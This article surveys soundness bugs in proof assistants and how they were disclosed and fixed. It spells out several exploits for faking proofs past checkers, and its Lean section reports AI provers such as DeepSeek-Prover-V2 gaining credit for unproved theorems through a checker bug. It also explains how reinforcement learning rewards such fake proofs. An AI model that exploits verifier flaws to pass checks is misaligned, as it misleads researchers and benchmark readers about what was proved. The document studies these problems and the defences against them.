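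The same weakness reappeared years later in a different form. Debian's copy of the Rocq test *bug_21053.v* contains a function that passes a number through an equality between the type of natural numbers and itself, then calls itself on the result. Such an equality normally leaves the number unchanged, but some extensions of the logic allow one that turns 0 into 1. The function's value at 1 would then be its own successor, which is impossible. The test now checks that Rocq rejects the function.

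### Stérin's search for proofs of False

Stérin had first tested whether AI could write valid proofs, and described the results in February 2026 in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 Rocq lemmas behind BB(4), a result about how long a very small computing machine can run before it stops, and 70 per cent of its proofs were shorter than the originals.

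In March he reported a search for false proofs. Agents running Opus 4.6 spent about 72 hours of compute trying to prove False. Besides the list of past bugs, they had hints from experts. The results differed sharply between the four checkers:

| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

Nanoda is the independent Lean checker written in Rust, and lean4lean is the one written in Lean.

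Two of the Rocq bugs that VulnCheck credits to Stérin again involve functions that the guard checker wrongly accepted. In the first, several functions call one another, and an argument grows between calls. VulnCheck explains that the guard checker still treated the argument as smaller because it kept outdated information from an enclosing function. This produced a number equal to its own successor, which led to a proof of False. The flaw had been in Rocq since version 8.20.

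In the second, a recursive function is passed to another function, which then calls it on an argument that is not smaller. If the other function is an ordinary definition, the guard checker inspects its body and finds the illegal call. According to VulnCheck, the checker did not track such calls if the other function was itself recursive. This made it possible to define a statement equal to its own negation, a formal relative of "this sentence is false". If the statement holds, so does its negation, which is a contradiction, so the statement must be false. But then its negation is true, and because the two are equal, the statement is also true.

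Neither proof needed an added axiom, a plugin or a disabled safety check, and `Print Assumptions` reported nothing unusual about either. The attacks were therefore much more serious than many on the list, which need a special plugin or a corrupted file. An AI prover that writes only ordinary Rocq code could have used them.

### Why the counts for Rocq and Lean are not comparable

The agents found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, but this does not establish that Lean's kernel is safer, because the hints affected how well the agents could search. An expert who points to a fragile part of a kernel may save days of unproductive work. A list of past bugs similarly shows which features have failed before and what a successful exploit looks like. Rocq has two decades of such examples, and developers helped during the search.

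Advice about one kernel is also of limited use for another. Rocq's kernel contains a guard checker with complicated rules, while Lean's has none because Lean translates recursive functions into a simpler form before they reach the kernel. A hint about nested recursive functions could therefore lead to a bug in Rocq but be no help in finding one in Lean.

This difference in design may make it harder to get an invalid proof past Lean's kernel. Measuring this would require giving the agents equally good hints and equal time on each system, and repeating the search several times. The result for Lean shows only that this search found nothing. Lean's official kernel did have soundness bugs, as the releases of July and August 2026 later showed.

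It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the Rocq result, because the experiment included neither a run without hints, to show what the agents could do alone, nor a comparison with experts working for the same time without agents. It does show that people who know Rocq well can quickly find several serious bugs with the help of a widely available model. That alone changes the risk, since some of those people may have a reason to keep a bug to themselves.

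The three failures in nanoda and lean4lean matter to users who rely on a second, independent checker to verify their proofs. Ramana Kumar's proof of July 2026 needed one bug in Lean's kernel and another in nanoda. The experiment suggests that bugs in nanoda were not especially hard to find.

### How quickly the fixes came

Stérin reported his findings on public chat and GitHub, and Rocq developers responded while the agents were still searching. By 5 March, he said, they had fixed all seven bugs. He probably began the search after his 17 February post about honest proofs, in which case no fix took more than 16 days.

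The Rocq Prover change log for version 9.2.0 links a single fix by Yann Leray to three of the bugs, issues 21682, 21683 and 21701. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72705*, an entry for the CVE number that one of the bugs received in August, identifies issue 21683 as the bug involving the statement equal to its own negation. The other two issues are probably Stérin's as well.

GitHub numbers issues and proposed changes in one sequence, and Leray's repair is number 21684, so he must have opened it very soon after the first two reports. The third report came later, and he resolved it in the same change. The kernel section of the change log has no separate entries for the other four bugs, so the evidence for how quickly they were fixed is Stérin's own statement.

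Most users had to wait longer. The stable version at the time, 9.1.1, had come out on 2 February (Rocq Prover, 2026). Version 9.2.0 was announced on the Rocq Prover forum on 7 April, about a month after Stérin reported that the work was complete. During that month, anyone could read about the bugs on GitHub and use them against people still running the stable version.

An embargo might have shortened this exposure, but only if the developers had also kept the repairs and their tests out of the public repository until the release. They would have had to review and test the changes privately, and several of them were helping Stérin in public when the bugs were discovered. They could also have kept the reports public and reduced the delay by releasing earlier.

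### Seven bugs against about one a year

Stérin put the earlier rate at about one such bug a year. The list's 56 entries cover roughly twenty years, or almost three a year, but many of those bugs crashed the program, needed a malicious plugin or affected only an unusual feature. One a year is plausible if the count includes only proofs of False that a user could write in ordinary code.

The rate may have been rising before Stérin's search. Rocq Prover's September announcement, *Release of Rocq 9.1* (2025), listed the fix for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies" first among the main changes. The Rocq Prover change log for that release attributes three separate inconsistencies to the guard checker. One arose because the checker skipped some of a recursive function's arguments, another from nested definitions by cases, and the third from an error in how the checker simplified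 expressions.

Seven in about two weeks is a large increase, even compared with three in one release. The code may contain fewer than seven separate mistakes, though, because Leray's one repair dealt with three reports. Once the agents had found a weak spot, they could probably produce several variations on the same attack. A good first hint would also raise the count, since the agents can use each exploit as a model for the next.

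The search also did not find every fault in the guard checker. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another, which it credits to Leray and Jonathan Brossard and which still affected version 9.2.0. When a function passes its argument through an equality between types, the guard checker keeps using information that the conversion has made wrong. This flaw is closely related to the one Dénès explained on the mailing lists in January 2014.

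## Isabelle and the HOL systems: reports on mailing lists and a bounty

The developers of Isabelle and the HOL systems have discussed inconsistencies mostly on mailing lists. The archives are public, but readers usually have to piece together a flaw's history from old messages. In September 2015, Isabelle's developers and users spent several days arguing on one of these lists about whether a published proof of False was a bug.

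### Where reports go

Isabelle is a joint project of Lawrence Paulson in Cambridge and Tobias Nipkow in Munich. Its community page directs people with problems to isabelle-users, a mailing list with a public archive, and suggests isabelle-dev for advanced users. The download page for the 2016 release mentions a wiki and Stack Overflow, but particularly recommends the mailing lists. The isabelle-dev list was still active in January 2025, when its members discussed *An Isabelle Foundation?* (2025).

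The HOL systems take their name from higher-order logic and descend from HOL88, a Cambridge program of the 1980s. HOL4 is the current version of that line. John Harrison wrote HOL Light, which has a much smaller kernel, and Mark Adams wrote HOL Zero, which is less ambitious and built mainly to be trustworthy. HOL4's developers have a public mailing list, and the code for both HOL4 and HOL Light is on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue.

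None of these projects appears to advertise a private channel for soundness bugs. Anyone wanting to report one confidentially would have to write to a developer personally, with no agreed deadline and no rule about who else may know.

### The circular definition

Isabelle and the HOL systems follow the LCF approach, named after a 1970s proof assistant. Theorems are values of a special type in the programming language, and only the kernel's functions can create them, so ordinary proof tools have to go through the kernel, as in Lean.

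Definitions need separate protection because the user does not prove them. An ordinary definition is harmless, since it only names something the user could already describe. A circular definition can be dangerous, because a user who could define a statement c as "not c" could immediately prove False.

Isabelle has to look for such circles because it lets users declare a constant first and define it later, separately for each type of object. This feature, called overloading, lets the plus sign mean one thing for numbers and another for matrices. The 2014 and 2015 releases recorded which constants each definition depended on and rejected any circle among them, but they did not follow these dependencies through types.

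Ondřej Kunčar found a circle that escaped the check. Kunčar and Popescu, in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, give the example, which looks like this in simplified notation:

```
declare  c : truth value          (no definition yet)
define   T = the type whose elements are True and c
define   c = "T has more than one element"
```

If c is true, then True is the only element of T, so c is false by its definition. If c is false, then T has two elements, True and False, so c is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

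Isabelle accepted the definition of T because c was still undefined. It then accepted the definition of c because that definition mentions only T, and the checker had no record that T depended on c.

Peter Lammich, an Isabelle user in Munich, posted a version that is harder to detect. He replaced the last line with a definition involving any statement P that the author would like to "prove":

```
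define   c = if T has only one element then P, else not P
```

T has only one element exactly when c is true. If T has one element, c is true, and c is defined to equal P in that case, so P is true. If T has two elements, c is false, and c is defined to equal "not P" in that case, so P is again true. The argument works for every P. Lammich used Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true, so his definitions do not create a contradiction. The proof contains no number theory, but a reviewer who searched the file for a proof of False would find nothing.

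Lammich left the final step to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that searches for proofs automatically. He expected that as such tools improved, one would eventually prove a user's theorem from unrelated, inconsistent definitions without the user noticing. Paulson answered that Sledgehammer shows which facts it has used, so users can look for irrelevant ones. That check depends on someone reading the list, so it would be a weak defence for a large collection of machine-written proofs that nobody intends to read.

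### A year of rumours and private messages

Kunčar published a patch for Isabelle2014 on a web page that is also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*. The page includes the proof of False as a file and gives commands for applying and removing the patch. Users who knew about the page could therefore reproduce the contradiction and fix their own copies. However, the official Isabelle2015 release still had the flaw.

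Makarius Wenzel, who maintains Isabelle's core and prepares its releases, complained on isabelle-users in September 2015 about rumours and private threads claiming that the system was inconsistent. He traced them to summer 2014. Lammich wrote that nobody had ever discussed the matter openly and that part of what he knew was hearsay. Even Paulson thought the patch was already in Isabelle. Lars Noschinski, another user, offered a likely explanation for the confusion. He wrote that there had been two patches, one that fixed a mistake in the existing check and one that extended the check to types, and that as far as he knew only the first was in Isabelle.

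This case is a poor test of full openness, because for a year the flaw was neither secret nor properly announced. It was not an embargo either, since no one had agreed on a publication date and the people who knew about the flaw had different ideas of what the maintainers intended to do.

The argument was public by 16 September. That day Ramana Kumar, who would write the Lean exploit of July 2026, showed colleagues in Australia that he could prove False in Isabelle2015 without triggering a warning or adding an axiom. They asked why the developers had not used the existing patch. The next day he told the mailing list that rumours about Isabelle's developers were unavoidable at that point.

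### Was it a bug?

Paulson defined a soundness bug as one where the system turns a valid expression or proof state into something wrong. He did not think the flaw met this definition, because Isabelle had only failed to forbid nonsensical definitions. He pointed out that users could write circular definitions throughout the 1990s, as the documentation acknowledged, and that no existing user was affected when the developers tightened the check. In his experience, people more often wasted work by proving theorems about conditions nothing could satisfy. He still wanted the new check in Isabelle.

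Wenzel considered Kumar's proof the result of a misunderstanding, because Isabelle's manual described type definitions as "axiomatic", meaning that users were responsible for avoiding nonsense. By this reasoning, the patch added a feature rather than correcting an error, and a wait of a few months was normal. He also denied that a prover can ever be called "fixed", because any change may make things worse.

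Andrei Popescu, Kunčar's co-author, replied that users must choose meaningful definitions, but the system must ensure they are consistent. He said he had learned this from Paulson's own papers and books. Jasmin Blanchette, a researcher who had read the same textbook, agreed. Adams recalled that in the late 1980s the developers of HOL had fixed a similar flaw that had let a definition mention types on its right-hand side that did not appear on its left. Nipkow, who had the least patience with the discussion, wrote that nobody needed circular definitions and that a solution with code had been available for a year.

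Popescu's side had the better case, although Wenzel was right that the manual contained a warning. The main reason is that if definitions are safe, someone reading a finished proof needs to understand only those that the theorem depends on. Lammich's example shows that otherwise the reader has to examine every definition in the file and in every library it imports, including those unrelated to the theorem. Johannes Hölzl, who worked on Isabelle's libraries, said that a printout of one hierarchy of definitions had filled a huge poster and that parts of it were still unclear to him.

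### The effect on certification

Burkhart Wolff's team was using Isabelle in a security evaluation of the PikeOS operating system. He told the list that the evaluators and representatives of the BSI, the German government's information security agency, had heard about the paper. A long debate followed, and the story had become badly distorted as people retold it. His team had already written a guide that banned the dangerous combination of commands. Holger Blasum, who worked on the same evaluation, reported that an early attempt to rule out one of the commands had only made people more curious, and that they had begun experimenting with the example themselves.

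*Isabelle in Certification Processes* (Nemouchi, Feliachi and colleagues, December 2015) sets out mandatory guidelines for evaluators of certifications that use Isabelle. Such guidance is useful to anyone who has to work with a flawed release, and an embargo would have made it hard to distribute widely.

Users could not simply recheck their proofs with another program, as Rocq users can with coqchk. Isabelle could record complete proofs for an independent checker, but Noschinski said that people did this only for the main library, and even there it often failed for lack of resources. David Cock had tried it on the proofs for seL4, a verified operating system kernel, and quickly ran out of memory on a machine that he recalled having 192 gigabytes. A separate checker would also have needed its own test for circular definitions, because every step in the proof of False was valid once Isabelle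 had accepted the definitions of c and T.

The inconsistency probably did not damage existing mathematics. According to Nipkow, Kunčar had searched Isabelle's own libraries and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection of Isabelle developments, and found no circular definitions of this kind. Nobody could search private company projects in the same way.

### The repair and the published proof

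Wenzel began studying the patch soon after the public argument and spent several days writing his own changes. He then announced that the coming winter release, Isabelle2016, would check type definitions too, and he rewrote the manual's section on them. Users now have to mark a type as "overloaded" if it depends on a constant that is still undefined. Popescu later showed on the list that Isabelle2016 rejects Kunčar's circular example but accepts a harmless variant in which T contains only True.

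The repair was small. Isabelle already had a graph of dependencies between constants, and Kunčar's patch added types to it. The graph then shows that T and c depend on each other, so the existing search for cycles finds the problem. Kunčar measured no slowdown when he built all of Isabelle's libraries and the Archive of Formal Proofs. The developers of Rocq had a harder time fixing their guard checker in 2014, because they had to avoid rejecting useful functions.

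Wenzel had wanted a mathematical justification before he accepted the patch, which is one legitimate reason for the delay. Kunčar and Popescu supplied it in their paper by proving that definitions cannot introduce a contradiction if no two of them overlap and every chain of dependencies, including those through types, eventually ends. The usual proof for HOL gives every type a meaning first and then every constant. This fails if a type depends on a constant, so they assigned meanings to both together, in the order of the dependencies.

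The theorem does not protect users who add their own axioms. Popescu gave the example of a theory with an axiom that no type has exactly N elements, for some suitable N. The theory may be consistent, but an ordinary definition of a type with N elements makes it inconsistent.

Wenzel posted a long review of the paper on the list and recommended acceptance, though he objected to its description of the change as a correction. Popescu promised to adopt some of the manual's terminology in the journal version. Part of the public dispute thus improved the paper and the manual. A private exchange might have done the same, but fewer people would have been able to object.

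Outsiders also found mistakes in the theory behind the repair. *A Verified Cyclicity Checker* formalises Kunčar's argument about circular dependencies and shows that one step compared the sizes of types incorrectly and that real definitions could not satisfy one of his conditions. The paper repairs the argument and presents a new algorithm and a checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The checker found no cycles in dependencies taken from Isabelle theories. This is the clearest benefit of publication in the whole case, because outsiders needed the details to correct the argument.

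An embargo would probably not have led to an earlier official fix. Wenzel had the report and a working patch but did not consider the matter urgent. A fixed deadline might have helped, since users would have known when to expect either a new release or a full explanation. Lammich wanted an emergency release, Isabelle2015-1, with only the patch added to the current version. The archive does not record one, and users of the official system had to wait for Isabelle2016.

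The developers continued to discuss such problems in public. In a later discussion about circular reasoning through parallel threads of computation, Wenzel suggested building an independent HOL proof checker in a different programming language.

### The HOL Zero reward

In *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* (2018), a thread on a logicians' mailing list, one participant compared Paulson's view of definitions with a common attitude that users of HOL Light should take care not to exploit its known bugs. These bugs come mostly from OCaml, the language Harrison wrote HOL Light in, and Adams designed HOL Zero to avoid them.

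The best-known example involves strings, which programs could modify after creation in older versions of OCaml. A theorem refers to its constants by name, and each name is a string. A user could ask the kernel for the name of a constant in a proved theorem and overwrite its letters, which would change the theorem without any proof step. Renaming "true" to "false" in this way is enough for a contradiction. HOL Zero copies strings whenever they pass between the user and the kernel, so the user can only alter a copy. Adams counted 21 places in the kernel where this copying happens.

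Adams described his reward in January 2012, after Matthias Schmalz asked on isabelle-users whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle. Adams paid $100 to anyone who found a new flaw in HOL Zero that could affect soundness. His website listed every such flaw found, including those he found himself, and he asked the developers of other systems to publish theirs. He also wrote that he could prove False in HOL Light in about five lines of code without leaving a trace in the system.

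Paulson replied that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug, but had often seen it spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms. Adams accepted that those problems were more important at the time, but he was worried about a future in which companies would pay contractors for proofs and some contractors would exploit flaws to get paid. He compared the lack of interest to how people had dismissed computer security in the 1970s and 1980s. He was right about the incentive, although the operators of today's proof bounties also have to worry about AI provers.

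Adams did not say in the 2012 thread how many rewards he had paid, or to whom, so it is hard to tell how much scrutiny the reward attracted. It was still available in September 2015, when he invited Wenzel to claim it by demonstrating an attack through OCaml's error handling. A hundred dollars is much less than a fraudulent proof could be worth to a contractor. The reward probably appealed mostly to people who would have reported a flaw anyway, and the public list may have been the more valuable part of the scheme.

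In the 2015 thread, Adams also described a flaw that he could safely disclose in full. HOL Light's kernel uses machine integers to count the type variables in a new type definition. On a 32-bit system, a definition with 2^30 type variables would overflow the counter and produce a wrong theorem. Adams considered this almost impossible in practice. HOL Zero avoids the overflow by using integers of unlimited size, which took 14 extra lines of code.

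### Kernel bugs that survive in memory

On 1 October 2007 Hasan Amjad asked the HOL developers' list how many soundness bugs people had found in released versions over the past decade. He wanted the number for a grant proposal. Konrad Slind, one of HOL4's developers, remembered a bug that a colleague named Bruno had noticed while reading the kernel's source code. Before that, he could recall none since about 1990 or 1991. Homeier (2007) then added one that his friend Ray Toal had found, he believed, in 1994.

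Toal's bug was in the rule that replaces a type variable, a placeholder for any type, with a particular type. According to Homeier, the rule mishandled type variables in a theorem's assumptions, and Toal could prove "1 = 2" or something similar. One way this can happen is as follows:

1. Assume that any two objects of type A are equal, where A is a type variable. The assumption trivially implies itself.
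2. Replace A with the type of numbers, but only in the conclusion. The faulty theorem is now that if any two objects of type A are equal, then any two numbers are equal.
3. Turn the assumption into an ordinary "if" inside the conclusion, and replace A there with a type that has a single element.
4. The condition is now true, so any two numbers are equal, and in particular 1 = 2.

A correct rule would change A on both sides in step 2, giving only the harmless statement that if all numbers are equal, then all numbers are equal.

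HOL Light's history is similarly patchy. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Carneiro and Rute (2021) recalled that Robert Solovay and Tom Hales had each found an inconsistency in its kernel and that both bugs were fixed, but they could not find documentation of either bug. Neither discussion suggests that anyone had tried to hide the bugs. The details depended on people remembering them, and Rocq's list and Adams's website both address this problem.

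The lack of records also makes it hard to estimate how common such bugs are. Wenzel estimated from his own experience that, over the previous 10 to 15 years, people looking for problems in Isabelle had found about two artificial ones a year, and that someone had met a problem in real work once every two or three years. Adams (2016) wrote that virtually all theorem provers, including HOL Light and Isabelle, had been unsound in some earlier version.

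Formal verification has since reduced part of this risk for HOL Light. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved its kernel sound, including the rules for definitions, and produced a verified implementation in the language CakeML. Their proof covers the logic of the OCaml version that most people run, but not OCaml itself, so someone could still have overwritten the letters in a theorem.

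## Lean flaws met by AI provers and proof bounties, 2025 to January 2026

In 2012, Mark Adams worried that contractors would exploit a prover's flaws to get paid. In May 2025, Lean users found that an AI model had earned credit for theorems it had not proved. In January 2026, one of those users posted a fake proof that someone could have used to claim a bounty. Users discussed both cases on the Lean community's public chat.

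### The missing theorems of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that writes Lean proofs, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger version had solved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench. To their surprise, the smaller version solved 13 problems that the larger one could not. They credited a technique it had learned in training that used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set to a natural number.

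Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, drew the Lean community's attention to the results. On 1 May Wang Jingting, who had been trying the small model, replied that both Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. This command searches the library for theorems that might help with the current step. If none finishes the step, it fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so the user can keep working. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.

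Jason Rute noticed that one proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions, and Marco Dos Santos ran it through another checking program, which classed it as incomplete. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, publicly warned that the Putnam proofs were probably "nonsense" (InfoQ, 2025).

It took longer to work out why DeepSeek's own checks had passed them. Participants first suspected the program that DeepSeek used to run Lean, then a limit on how many messages the editor displays. About eighteen hours after Wang's message, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, posted a minimal example. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, simplified it further:

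```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0, the July 2024 version that DeepSeek used, printed some suggestions for this file but no error or warning. Zhu traced the silence through Lean's source code:

1. The second line mentions a type without saying which universe level it belongs to, and the statement of the theorem does not settle the question. Lean treats this as an error. `Cardinal.toNat` caused the same problem in the Putnam proof that Zhu tested.
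2. `apply?` finds nothing that proves False and inserts a placeholder. It also marks the placeholder as one whose error the user has already seen, although no error has appeared.
3. Lean hides any later error message that contains such a placeholder, since it would normally just repeat the first. The message about the universe level therefore disappears.
4. The hidden error still stops Lean from processing the theorem, so Lean never adds `f` to the environment and never reaches the step that warns about `sorry`.

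Huajian Xin, who had worked on the project before leaving, said that the previous model's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did too. If so, it counted a theorem that Lean had abandoned as a success. Several standard checks would have made the same mistake:

| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Result for the fake theorem |
|---|---|
| The editor | No errors or warnings |
| A full build of the project | Success |
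| lean4checker | Success, because there was no stored theorem to replay |
| The `#print axioms` command | An error, because Lean knew no theorem of that name |
| Rob Lewis's program for grading students' homework | "Declaration not found in submission" |

The fault was outside the kernel, which never received the theorem. Morrison called it a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because nobody could use `f` to prove anything else. Rute had first described it in stronger terms, and Patrick Massot, another participant, objected that "soundness bug" refers specifically to the kernel. Massot was right about the term, but the distinction did not help readers of the paper, who saw only the number of problems solved.

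Comparator would probably solve this problem, because it looks for the target theorem in the exported solution, and here the theorem was missing. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) doubt that it would in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*.

### The repair and the corrected scores

A change in Lean 4.13.0 had already removed the original fault, apparently by accident. On 3 May Zhu found a variant that still worked in the current version and opened a public issue. Morrison announced a fix two and a half days later. An embargo on the original fault would have achieved little, since DeepSeek had printed two examples in its paper before anyone understood them. Its team was also on holiday, so Rute (2025) left public instructions for their return in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*.

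George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked all 49 of the large model's proofs with SafeVerify, the tool GasStationManager had built for untrusted proofs, and all of them passed. Two of the formal statements turned out to be much easier than the original problems, which reduced the total to 47. According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek acknowledged in its revised paper that the small model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems.

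GasStationManager also suspected that one of the large model's proofs was fake. DeepSeek had published 439 solutions to miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and one of them relied on `apply?`. When the company revised its paper, that file disappeared and the large model's score in the matching category fell from 18 to 17. This is decent circumstantial evidence for the suspicion, but DeepSeek did not directly confirm it in the discussion.

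A public bug can also remain usable long after its repair if people keep the old software. In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* described another false success by the small DeepSeek model on Lean 4.9.0 and attributed it to the same bug. The cause may have been simpler, because this time `#print axioms` did find the theorem and listed the placeholder among its axioms. The checking server had searched the source for the word `sorry`, but `apply?` inserts the placeholder without writing that word in the source.

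### How training rewards a fake proof

DeepSeek trained its model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. According to Ren and colleagues, each round used 256 problems with 32 attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise, and the training method then compared the attempts at the same problem.

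Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a hard problem. Thirty-one are honest and fail. The other happens to combine `apply?` with a function that triggers the universe error, and the checker accepts it. Only that attempt is rewarded, so the update makes the model more likely to write something similar next time, regardless of why the checker accepted the proof or whether the model intended to deceive.

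DeepSeek chose problems that were difficult but solvable, and the fewer honest attempts succeed, the more a fake proof stands out. An earlier stage of training also added accepted proofs to the examples that the next version learned from, so fake proofs could enter there too. For these reasons, GasStationManager advised laboratories to use the safest available checker from the start, even though it slows training, because repairing a model afterwards wastes the computing time already spent on it.

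The finished proofs fit this explanation. Zhu at first thought the two faults had combined by coincidence, but changed his mind because the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that only the small model had learned the exploit, which would explain why it did better than the large one on some problems.

Rute wondered why the model had not used `apply?` everywhere, since it could apparently "solve" anything. Leni Aniva replied that DeepSeek had probably not trained it for long enough, but nobody in the discussion had the training records. Another likely reason is that the exploit needed both `apply?` and a universe error, which a model would seldom combine by chance.

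Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained in this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three fake proofs from one family of models are too little evidence for a claim that broad, but later work gives it some support. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists nine kinds of cheating in Lean code from a prover that had learned to exploit its reward. Its developers responded by comparing the structure of each submitted proof with that of the original problem.

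### Hanson's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (28 December 2025), Rute asked the community to test comparator thoroughly before anyone really needed it. He did not know whether anyone was using it, and he worried that he was paying too much attention to dishonest proofs, which had been rare so far.

A week later, at 21:59 on 4 January 2026, Hanson (2026) posted *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, which included a short file that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean reported that the proof used a single, standard axiom. The file passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, but comparator rejected it.

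SafeVerify began as an adaptation of lean4checker. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that it also checks that the submission proves the required statement and uses only the three standard axioms. The problem here was a number, and neither check caught it because Hanson's file proved the right statement from permitted axioms.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The kernel calculates with them using fast machine routines and does not check that the numbers it receives are well formed. Hanson used a low-level function to relabel −4,294,967,296 as a natural number without converting it. A metaprogram then put this malformed number into a definition and passed it to the kernel.

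The kernel's fast routines computed that the malformed number was neither less than or equal to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than it. One of the two must hold for any genuine natural number, so Hanson had a contradiction and could prove Fermat's Last Theorem from it.

Lean saves compiled proofs in files that closely reproduce the objects in its memory. lean4checker and SafeVerify load these files directly, so they passed the malformed number to the kernel intact, and the kernel made the same mistake. Comparator first exports the proof as text, and the export printed the number as 4294967296. Comparator then read this text back as an ordinary number far below N. The claim that the number was not less than or equal to N was now false, so the kernel rejected the proof.

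Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, said numbers were a side issue, since an attacker could probably craft a compiled file with other malformed objects and the kernel could not check for all of them. GasStationManager thought the kernel should still handle its own numbers safely. Böving replied that everyday Lean is fast because it assumes a well-meaning user, and that its weaknesses against a hostile one are "likely unfixable or very hard to fix". He suspected that similar tricks would work against Rocq.

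### Five and a half hours

GasStationManager replied to Hanson at 23:25 and announced a fix for SafeVerify at 03:29 on 5 January. His tool was supposed to reject definitions that Lean marks as unsafe, including the one Hanson had used to make his number. But it checked for them only after the replay, which had already left them out. He moved the check ahead of the replay.

Other participants then helped him refine the tool. It also banned "partial" functions, which may never finish running. Rute pointed out that people might need these functions to write legitimate tactics, and Aaron Liu added that partial functions cause no soundness problems. By 09:24 GasStationManager had made the ban optional.

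The fix stopped Hanson's file but probably not every attack of this kind, because someone who tampered with a compiled file directly might not need an unsafe definition for SafeVerify to find. Böving thought the only consistent defence was to avoid loading such files at all.

Public posting brought a fix in under six hours, but until then anyone could copy the exploit and use it against a service that relied on SafeVerify. Hanson also said in the first message that comparator resisted the attack, so operators immediately knew of a safer alternative. Nobody in the thread reported a theft or a false claim.

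Hanson thought someone could in principle have used the exploit to claim bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a blockchain site that rewards Lean proofs, so he alerted its operator, Vadim Fomin. Fomin answered that the site ran on play money because he was not confident it was robust. When Fomin proposed such a system in November 2024, Mario Carneiro warned him that Lean was not designed for it and that money would encourage people to look for exploits. With real money and automatic payments, five and a half hours would have been plenty of time to collect a bounty.

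### Who is the adversary?

Vlad Tsyrklevich could see why AI companies would worry about fake proofs, but asked why he or anyone else should. He was more concerned that a malicious file could install a backdoor on his computer when he opened it in the editor. An attacker could also reach him through someone he trusted, such as a Mathlib reviewer.

Böving said that comparator was partly for automated competitions on blockchains and partly, he admitted, "a bit of a marketing thing". People post tricks online and claim that Lean is deeply flawed, and its developers cannot answer each one. He wanted an official judge that nobody could fool without finding a genuine kernel bug. Ramana Kumar's proof used such a bug in July 2026. Tsyrklevich was unconvinced, because he expected nothing to come of blockchain projects and thought that people with delusions about their AI-written proofs would not accept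 any checker's verdict.

The two agreed more about the danger to users' machines. Comparator's sandbox already blocked network access, and Böving was willing to restrict it further. But Tsyrklevich pointed out that he would still be exposed while the people around him used Lean's ordinary settings. He wanted the same protection built into the editor. Böving thought that might happen eventually but would take much more work.

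Tsyrklevich's exception for AI companies was broader than he suggested. The DeepSeek proofs did not require a malicious author, and they had misled readers outside the company.

Later tools differ in whether they guard against cheating. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service for working with Lean, with a proof checker meant for cooperative users. The checker accepts a proof of False that a metaprogram has inserted without a kernel check, and AXLE's documentation tells anyone with potentially hostile proofs to add a stricter tool. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems try to prove mathematical conjectures, is designed for submitters who may cheat. It accepts a proof only if comparator does, and runs the model and the checker in separate containers without network access.

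## Lean in July 2026: the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for two kernel bugs six days apart, and AI was involved in both cases. Only one of the bugs affected Comparator.

### A temporary name in a hidden value

Patrick Hulin found issue 14484 with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. The bug concerned opaque declarations, which name a value but hide it, so later proofs can use the name but cannot compute with the value. The kernel still has to check the value once, when it receives the declaration.

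The kernel must check for free variables, among other things. Provers use these as temporary names partway through an argument, much as a mathematician writes "let n be a number" or "suppose that P holds". By the end of the argument, every supposition must become a visible condition of the theorem. If a stored value could keep a free variable, a theorem might rest on an assumption missing from its statement, and that assumption could be False itself. According to the Lean Language Reference, the repair "guards against free variables in opaque values", so the kernel evidently lacked this check.

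Comparator users were safe because a free variable has meaning only inside the process that created it, and comparator runs its kernel in a separate process. For this reason, only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, according to the Lean Language Reference.

Hulin's discovery matters more as evidence about AI. In March, Stérin's agents found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel. Four months later, one person working with a newer model found that the kernel was missing a check. The two searches probably differed in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the models improved.

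### From the Collatz repository to the patch

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception.

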